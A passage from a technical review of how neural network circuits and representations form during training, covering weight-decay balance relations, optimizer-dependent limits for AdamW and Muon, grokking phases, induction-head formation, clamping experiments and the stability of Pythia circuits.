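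For a single weight w with input 1, targets of 0.5 and 1.5, and η = λ = 0.1, learning contributes +0.141 in the steady state, weight decay −0.168 and noise +0.027, which add up to zero. At an exact stationary point of the average loss, learning and weight decay would cancel by themselves, each with a magnitude of 0.165.

Every example in this case has the same input, which hides a gap in the derivation. The equation accounts for how a step on one example changes that example's representation, but not for steps on other examples, which can undo the change in a real steady state. The equation is therefore an additional assumption about training and does not follow from stable averages alone.

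From this balance, the paper develops the Canonical Representation Hypothesis. It predicts that three matrices on each side of a layer become proportional to one another. Write H for the average of hhᵀ and G for the average of ggᵀ, with the subscript "in" for the corresponding averages at the layer's input:

| Alignment | Output side | Input side |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and gradient | H ∝ G | H_in ∝ G_in |
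| Representation and weights | H ∝ WWᵀ | H_in ∝ WᵀW |
| Gradient and weights | G ∝ WWᵀ | G_in ∝ WᵀW |

The last entry resembles the Neural Feature Ansatz, but uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the network's output. Ziyin and colleagues argue that this version is more fundamental because relabelling the outputs and adjusting the loss to match changes the Ansatz's prediction but not the new version's, even though the trained network is the same. They also prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse in the last layer of a classifier that fits its data perfectly, under a further condition on the gradients.

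If all six alignments hold, the layer can only rotate its input, discard some directions, and scale the remaining ones equally. Since h = Wa, H equals W·H_in·Wᵀ. If H_in is proportional to WᵀW, then H is proportional to (WWᵀ)². But H must also be proportional to WWᵀ, which is possible only if all the nonzero singular values of W are equal.

### Tests of the six alignments

To compare two matrices, Ziyin and colleagues calculated the correlation between their entries. They first rescaled each activation and gradient vector to the same length and subtracted the average, because alignment was strongest that way in pilot experiments.

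In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, the last two layers reached correlations above 0.7 early in training on CIFAR-10, and the correlations kept rising. In small fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved the alignment, and all six relations held closely when weight decay was strong. Later layers generally aligned better than earlier ones. In a ResNet-18 trained without labels, the fully connected layers aligned well, but the convolutional layers aligned less well.

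For a transformer with 100 million weights, the main test covered only one of the six relations, the match between representations and gradients at the outputs of the attention heads. This match was closer than the match between different heads, between a head's representations before and after training, or between random matrices of similar rank, which correlated at about 0.14. These comparisons rule out some trivial explanations.

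Ziyin and colleagues find that the hypothesis can hold in many cases but consider it highly unlikely that all six relations always hold perfectly in every layer. Their proof requires the average update to W and the average change in WWᵀ to both be zero. When the average update is zero, the average change in WWᵀ is E[ΔW·ΔWᵀ], which is zero only if every update is zero. Random batches normally prevent this, especially in early layers, where the updates point in many directions.

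If every small batch has a zero gradient, W must also have rank one. The exact theorem therefore does not cover the last layer of a working ten-class classifier, where the hypothesis fits best. The high correlations there are an empirical finding that the proof only partly explains.

Weak weight decay is another obstacle because some of the matrices must then differ in size by a factor of about λ², and training may take impractically long to reach such a solution. The theory predicts that H ∝ WWᵀ and G_in ∝ WᵀW will hold best, and they did in the fully connected networks.

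When only one relation on each side holds, the paper predicts power laws between the matrices rather than proportionality. In the transformer, the representation's size along each of its main directions grew as the cube of the corresponding gradient size in the first layer, as the square in the second, and in direct proportion in the later layers. The theory allows a wide range of positive powers, from ⅓ to 3, and does not predict which layer will follow which law.

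### Limits that depend on the optimizer

All the derivations so far use plain gradient steps. AdamW updates each weight by

new w = (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

where u is a running average of the weight's gradient divided by a running measure of its typical size. When the gradient is steady, u is close to +1 or −1. As long as u stays between these values, any excess of |w| over 1/λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step. This bound does not depend on the loss or on how far training has progressed.

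*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if the weights converge, their limit satisfies the KKT conditions for minimizing the data loss, without a penalty, subject to every weight being at most 1/λ in magnitude, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Each weight then either has zero gradient or sits at the bound, where a step against the gradient would push it outwards. The proof assumes training on the full data set, a learning rate that never increases but whose sum over all steps is infinite, and a running average of the gradient that is no longer than the running average of its size.

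The two-weight network shows how different these limits are. With λ = 0.1, AdamW's bound is 10, so (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) are both possible limits, each with an output of exactly 1. Plain gradient descent with the same λ must end with equal weights and an output of 0.9. With λ = 2, AdamW's bound is 0.5, and it can stop at (0.5, 0.5) with an output of 0.25, even though the gradient there is not zero. Plain gradient descent shrinks both weights to zero at this λ.

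Xie and Li tested the bound on a small two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text, with decay strengths λ of 1 and 2. The largest weight stayed near or below 1/λ with three settings of the running averages that met their conditions, but exceeded it with the common default setting. The default averages gradient size over a much longer period than the gradient itself, so a sudden large gradient can make u about 3. At a decay of 0.1, typical for language models, the bound is 10, so far above ordinary weights that it hardly constrains them.

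These limits seem to contradict the balanced matrices that Kobayashi and colleagues found with AdamW, since (5, 0.2) is not balanced. Part of the explanation is that real implementations add a small constant, ε, when dividing by the gradient's size. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, for weights well inside the bound, AdamW then comes to rest where training with an ordinary penalty of strength ελ would. But with ε = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.1, that strength is only 10⁻⁹.

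Noise is a more plausible explanation. Xie and Li point out that when noise dominates the gradient, it determines the gradient's measured size. If the noise has typical size σ, then u is roughly the average gradient divided by σ, and AdamW acts like ordinary weight decay of strength λσ. If σ is similar for all the weights in a pair of matrices, this decay would pull the two matrices towards balance.

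Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, keeping the singular vectors of the averaged gradient but setting all its nonzero singular values to 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that, with weight decay λ, this limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix to 1/λ. As with AdamW, any excess over the limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate, even with noisy gradients.

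They also state that, as the noise vanishes, Muon with a suitably falling learning rate converges to a KKT point of the loss under this constraint. The published proof infers that the weights converge because their steps shrink to zero, but shrinking steps can still add up to infinity, as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on do. A safer claim, like Xie and Li's, is that if the weights converge, they converge to a KKT point.

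The bound held in practice. With a decay of 2, the singular values in a ResNet-18 fell below 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. Chen and colleagues found that the bound also held in larger image classifiers and in language models with 100 and 300 million weights, with decays of 2 and 4. In a model with 500 million weights, the query, key and value matrices had visibly different singular values after training with Muon than after training with AdamW.

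Without weight decay, which margin problem applies depends on the optimizer. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves, under several assumptions, that if the direction of the weights converges under Adam, it satisfies the KKT conditions for maximizing the margin with a fixed limit on the size of the largest weight.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether these different limits lead to different circuits. In one experiment, a transformer learned to move around a cycle by different numbers of places. Networks trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW all seemed to miss what the moves had in common. The paper hypothesizes that Muon activates all the attention heads at once, so that different heads learn closely related moves. When the experimenters switched on the weights gradually during training with AdamW, the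 network did better on a move it had not seen. The loss function also mattered, since stochastic gradient descent missed the shared structure too when trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also reports that Muon, Adam and stochastic gradient descent learn systematically different features with the same architecture and training budget, but its results favour Muon. Both papers show that the optimizer affects what a network learns. Neither shows that the differences are caused by where training ends, and the hypothesis about attention heads is about the path training takes, specifically which parts begin to learn at the same time.

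### Balanced heads that look for different tokens

The balance between paired matrices constrains an attention head and, together with the penalty on singular values, helps explain why stronger weight decay leaves the head fewer directions for comparing tokens. But the balance does not determine which tokens the head compares.

Suppose each token has its own coordinate, and a head with balanced query and key matrices attends from "Professor" to positions whose previous token was also "Professor", as an induction head does. Shuffling the columns of the query matrix Q can make the head attend from "Professor" to positions after "river" instead. The shuffle leaves QQᵀ unchanged, so the two matrices are still balanced. Their product also keeps the same singular values and rank, and weight decay penalizes the original and shuffled heads equally.

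On ordinary text, the original head predicts the next token better than the shuffled one. That advantage can affect training only through the data gradient G, which cancels out of the balance equation.

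## Experiments that watch circuits form

The data gradient changes at every step, so researchers who study its effect on circuits save checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training and follow the circuits from one checkpoint to the next. Some also alter the training to find out what a circuit depends on. Their results test end-point explanations, which should let someone who knows where training ends predict at least part of what the researchers saw.

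### The phases of grokking

Grokking in modular addition is the most thoroughly studied case. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113. It soon got all its training sums right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000.

The finished network added with waves of five frequencies. Knowing these, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training with two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the network's scores, so it falls as the Fourier circuit improves. The excluded loss removes them and tests what remains on the training sums, so it rises once the network relies on the circuit instead of on memorized answers. The two measures divided training into three phases:

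| Epochs | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | The training loss and the excluded loss fell, and the network did not yet use the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | The excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank, while the training and test losses stayed flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Weight decay removed the memorized part, and the test loss suddenly dropped |

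So the circuit formed well before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases in a network that combined elements of a mathematical group, a task that includes modular addition as a special case. The phases partly overlapped.

At the learning rate and weight decay in Nanda's experiment, decay alone would shrink a weight about 3,000-fold over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The memorized part lasted through those epochs, so gradients must have kept restoring it while the training loss looked flat.

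One could have predicted the outcome, and that weight decay drives it, by comparing the efficiency of the two circuits. Nanda's networks took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay, and did not grok at all without regularization. But the comparison does not show the order or length of the phases. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come either, because they had no general criterion for it and their measures depend on frequencies that they read off the network after training.

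### Features that change while the loss is flat

A much stricter test of the flat stretch came in October 2026. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31. They chose the settings and a window of training, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, on trial runs. Then they started 20 new runs, each with 768 of the 961 possible sums, and looked at what happened inside the window:

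| | Start of window | End of window |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training sums | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on held-out sums | 0% | 92–98% |
| Fourier fraction of the features | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Length of the hidden weight matrix | about 130 | about 57 |

The training loss varied by only 6.3 to 7.8 per cent during this time. The Fourier fraction is the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on the sum a + b. Even the ideal network in the margin theorem has a fraction of 0.4, because squaring a sum of two waves also produces terms that depend on a − b, 2a and 2b.

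The loss stayed near 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.22 for the correct answer. Guessing among 31 answers would give a loss of 3.43. Cross-entropy also measures confidence, so a network can give the right answer for every training sum and still have a sizable loss.

A loss this flat might suggest a nearby stationary point, but the update rule rules out that inference. In plain gradient descent, the steps get shorter as the gradient shrinks. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan rescaled every step to the same length:

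new W = (1 − ηλ)W + η × (a matrix of length 1 computed from the gradient)

Here the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the hidden layer, the rule is a version of Muon without momentum. With η = 0.03, the lengths of that layer's gradient steps add up to 225 over the window, however small the gradient is. Steps can cancel each other, so this alone does not guarantee a useful change.

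Under this rule, a nonzero weight matrix stops changing only if each step exactly cancels the decay. This requires a nonzero gradient and a matrix length of 1/λ, which is about 67 for the hidden layer and 5 for the output layer. The output layer was at this length throughout the window. The hidden layer had only reached 57 by the end, so it was still changing.

The reported loss also leaves out weight decay. In plain gradient descent with the same λ, the penalty on the hidden weights would be 0.0075 times their squared length. The squared length fell from about 127 to about 25 over the window, so this penalty would have fallen by about 0.8, while the reported loss changed by only about 0.1.

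Most of the gain in the Fourier fraction came from removing other activity. The part of the activations that depends on a + b grew by 22 to 31 per cent, while the total variation fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. This resembles Nanda's cleanup phase. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate output layer to the training sums every 500 updates, without installing it in the network. This layer reached 90 per cent accuracy on held-out sums by update 6,500, over 3,000 updates before the network did, so the network had useful features before its own output layer was well fitted to them.

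This held in only 10 of 20 runs of a stricter test with modulus 23, which the researchers registered in advance. To pass, a run had to reach 90 per cent held-out accuracy before its loss fell noticeably, and the researchers had required 18 runs to pass. All 20 runs passed a second test that lowered the accuracy threshold to 50 per cent, but the researchers designed it after seeing the first result.

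Networks with three to five hidden layers met a related criterion in 117 of 120 runs at modulus 31, after tuning, but in only 9 of 160 runs at moduli 47 and 61. In a one-layer transformer, the training loss rose by a median of 33 per cent while accuracy on new sums improved, but only when the researchers added a scale factor to the output that shrank slowly during training. When they replaced the hidden-layer update in deeper networks with an ordinary gradient rescaled to a fixed length, the networks still generalized, but their loss fell as they did so. Networks can therefore generalize while the loss is flat, but whether they do depends on the settings.

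Two theorems prove that it can happen, both for networks with one hidden layer:

- The first applies to prime moduli of at least 101 and a specially chosen half of the sums. The loss stays within 0.0201 of its value for pure guessing, while held-out accuracy goes from zero to 100 per cent. At modulus 101, the network needs at least 515,302 hidden neurons.
- The second allows a random 80 per cent of the sums and a loss near any chosen positive level. It needs about 102 million neurons at modulus 101, and it holds only above some unspecified modulus. The Fourier fraction rises at every update but remains tiny for large moduli.

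Both start from weights constructed for the proof, and neither shows that training from random weights reaches such a region. They also cover only a limited window, with no weight decay on the output layer.

An observer could have used the margin theorem to predict that waves would eventually appear. But the loss was flat at update 4,500, and anyone who took that as the end of training would have analysed a network that got every held-out sum wrong.

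### When induction heads form

In language models, induction heads form very early in training. Barez and colleagues recount that the models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* acquired them between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The training loss showed only a small bump, but a more specific measure, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, changed abruptly because the models had become much better at using earlier text.

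Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found similar timing in Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints each. In most models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, about 1% of the way through the run. The circuit therefore existed for nearly the whole run before any equations that hold at the end of training could apply.

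The random starting weights seem to have little effect on when circuits form. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared 14-million-weight Pythia models that started from different random weights, and found that heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same checkpoints in all of them. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are useful most often, which would explain why models of different sizes learn them after similar amounts of text. But all the Pythia models saw the same data, so comparing them cannot show how the timing would change with different text.

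### Holding parts of a circuit fixed

Observation alone cannot show which part of an induction circuit delays the rest. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) therefore used a method they call clamping, in which they supplied some parts of the computation artificially from the start of training and let the network learn the others.

The network was a small transformer with two attention layers, trained on synthetic data. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two images again. The network had to give that image's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to get the answer from earlier in the same sequence.

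The loss first plateaued with accuracy at 50 per cent, when the network gave equal weight to the two labels in the sequence regardless of which image each belonged to. Like the n-gram plateaus, this plateau corresponded to a simpler partial solution, and Singh and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a saddle. The loss then dropped sharply as induction heads formed.

Parts that depend on each other can produce such a delay even if each would learn smoothly on its own. For example, suppose three weights all start at 0.1 and are trained without weight decay until their product reaches 1. Under gradient flow, the product takes about 9.1 units of time to reach 0.5. Fixing one weight at its final value of 1 shortens this to 2.3 units, and fixing two shortens it to 0.6 and removes the plateau.

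Singh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the transformer, using a version with a single head in the second layer:

| Parts supplied from the start | How the rest formed |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| The attention pattern of a previous-token head | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
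| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth |
| Everything except copying | Smooth |

They conclude that three sub-circuits interact. One carries information about the previous token forward, one matches the current image with the earlier one, and one copies the label. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two. The division also explained why using more kinds of image slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching.

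You couldn't tell from an exact description of the finished circuit which of its three parts had delayed the others. A saddle explains the delay better, but researchers needed an experiment to find out which part was slowest for which data.

The full network also learned more induction heads than it needed. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The strongest could solve 98 per cent of cases alone, and the other seven together did about as well. Three previous-token heads fed into these induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, the network still learned the task, whichever head they chose, but more slowly.

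The zero-gradient condition would not have predicted this redundancy. If two heads attend to the same position, the output depends only on the sum of what they copy, so the data loss doesn't determine how much each head contributes. Switching off one head at a time in the finished network would not have revealed the redundancy either, because seven of the eight heads would have looked useless. The head that learned fastest on its own also became the strongest in the full network, but the order of the others did not match, so heads evidently affect each other as they form.

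*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had already reported a related intervention on language models, which built the previous-token step into the attention calculation so that a single layer could perform induction. Barez and colleagues report that one-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and that in deeper models the change came earlier. Knowing that the circuit normally needs two layers is enough to predict the first result, but not how much earlier the change would come.

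### Circuits that fade

A circuit can also disappear long before training ends. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used synthetic data that a transformer could handle either by using the examples in its input, which is called in-context learning, or by storing the answers in its weights. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to stored answers, while the training loss kept falling.

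*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later strategy was more complicated than plain memorization, combining information in the weights with information from the context. This hybrid competed with in-context learning and eventually replaced it, but the two shared some sub-circuits. In this set-up, in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself and developed only because the hybrid was slowly forming at the same time. Singh and colleagues used this account to find a version of the task in which in-context learning persisted.

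End-point analysis would describe the hybrid correctly, and if the hybrid had a lower loss, that would be a reason to expect the network to end up with it. But the analysis would not show that the network had once relied on a different strategy, or that this earlier strategy had depended on the hybrid that later replaced it.

Something similar may happen in language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) in which some induction heads turned into function vector heads, which represent the task shown by a set of examples. These heads came to account for most of the models' ability to learn from a few examples in the input. A researcher who found only the function vector heads could easily miss that some of them began as induction heads.

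### The same algorithm in different heads

Public checkpoints let researchers check whether a circuit stays the same after it forms. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for four simple tasks through the Pythia checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

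They examined one task most closely, in which the model reads "Anna and Tom went to a shop, and Anna gave a drink to" and should predict "Tom". In the finished models, some heads detect that "Anna" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

The individual heads changed function during training, though performance on the tasks barely changed. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another specialized in continuing sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost this function near the end of training, just as a different head gained it.

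The algorithm was much more stable than the heads that carried it out. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the name circuit contributed at successive checkpoints of models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. After the circuit had formed, the contributions were generally above 50 per cent and never shifted dramatically when heads changed roles. Larger models tended to use larger circuits, whose members changed less.

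For this task, then, analyzing the last checkpoint would have predicted the algorithm that earlier checkpoints used, but not which heads carried it out. FACT and the balance relations concern particular weight matrices, which changed. The exchanges do not prove that the gradient was large, since weights can also drift along a valley of equally good solutions.

The evidence comes from one family of models, on tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues consider it very possible that harder tasks, which more algorithms can solve, would show different trends. Later work by van der Wal and colleagues (2025) on fifty Pythia runs supports the finding that the timing is consistent. Barez and colleagues report that capabilities generally emerged at similar stages in these runs, though a few runs differed substantially.

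### Early changes with late effects

Some experiments change when a structure forms to see what it affects. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appeared suddenly in models trained to fill in missing words, shortly before the models improved on a test of grammar. When the researchers suppressed the patterns, the improvement came later. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this as confirmation that the attention patterns bring about the grammatical ability. The delay is better evidence than the order of events alone, since something else could have caused both the patterns and the improvement.

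In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied networks partway through training and continued training the copies with different random batches. According to Barez and colleagues, copies that separated early could end in different valleys, with higher loss on the straight line between them, while copies that separated later usually ended at points joined by a straight line of low loss. By this measure, training had settled on a region long before it finished.

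We can be less certain that it had also settled on a circuit. Barez and colleagues warn that two networks without a barrier between them may still use different mechanisms. Conversely, a barrier can separate networks that use the same mechanism, as the two-weight network shows. With λ = 0.1, its two minima compute the same function and each have a loss of 0.095, but the straight line between them crosses the origin, where the loss is 0.5.

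The clearest case of an early structure that remains after it stops being useful comes from image classifiers. Some neurons respond mainly to one class of image, which makes them attractive to researchers looking for interpretable parts, but removing them from a trained network often does little harm. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn them at all.

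One study measured the class selectivity of each neuron in ResNet-50, using its average activity for the class that activates it most and its average for all other classes. Selectivity is the difference between the two averages divided by their sum, so averages of 3 and 1 give 0.5. During the first epoch of training on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply throughout the network. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers, without disappearing, and stayed high in the last layers.

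Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. The network learned significantly worse when they applied the penalty from the start, but it made little difference when they applied it from epoch 5 onward. Removing selective neurons also did more damage early in training than later, although removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage.

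They suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut while the network still behaves almost like a linear one. It is unknown how this shortcut helps later learning. The penalty may also interfere with early training in ways unrelated to selectivity, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the timing matters than for any explanation of why.

A researcher who analyzed only the finished network would correctly find that it hardly depends on these neurons in its early and middle layers. The researcher could not explain why the neurons are there, and might well look for a function they serve in the final computation.

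### End points or training paths

Biderman and colleagues use the selective neurons to argue that interpretability research relies too heavily on finished models. They point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and so cannot distinguish a lasting mechanism from an accident of one run. Some methods find plausible features in untrained networks with random weights. Comparing a trained network with its own initial state would expose such cases. They want a theory that lets developers predict what training will produce, intervene when it goes wrong, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties.

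Training paths are also hard to analyse, which is a good argument for studying end points. Even Simon and colleagues, who are confident that a theory of training dynamics is coming, describe those dynamics as nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional. The exact results mostly require special starting weights or very simple data. Clamping has worked on a two-layer transformer with synthetic sequences, and Nanda's measures apply to small networks on one arithmetic task. FACT, by contrast, requires no assumption about the data and can be checked on a single saved network, including one trained on photographs.

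But FACT needs a gradient close to zero, and the large runs on ImageNet and on text did not reach that point, so it applies to real data more readily than to real training runs. The objection about synthetic data is also stronger against theories of the training path than against observations of it, because Tigges and colleagues studied models trained on ordinary text, and Ranadive and colleagues studied a standard classifier trained on photographs.

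Biderman and colleagues propose prediction as the test, and so far studies of training paths have not done especially well on it. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all demonstrations that an internal change precedes a change in behaviour are retrospective. One of the most striking successful predictions was that a network would lose an algorithm it had already learned, and it came from comparing the efficiency of two end points.

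Many studies of how circuits develop during training also start from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues needed its frequencies to trace the circuit back through training, and Tigges and colleagues identified the name circuit at the last checkpoint before testing for it at earlier ones. Such measures can track a circuit that survives to the end of training, but they would miss one that fades earlier, as in-context learning did in the synthetic experiments.
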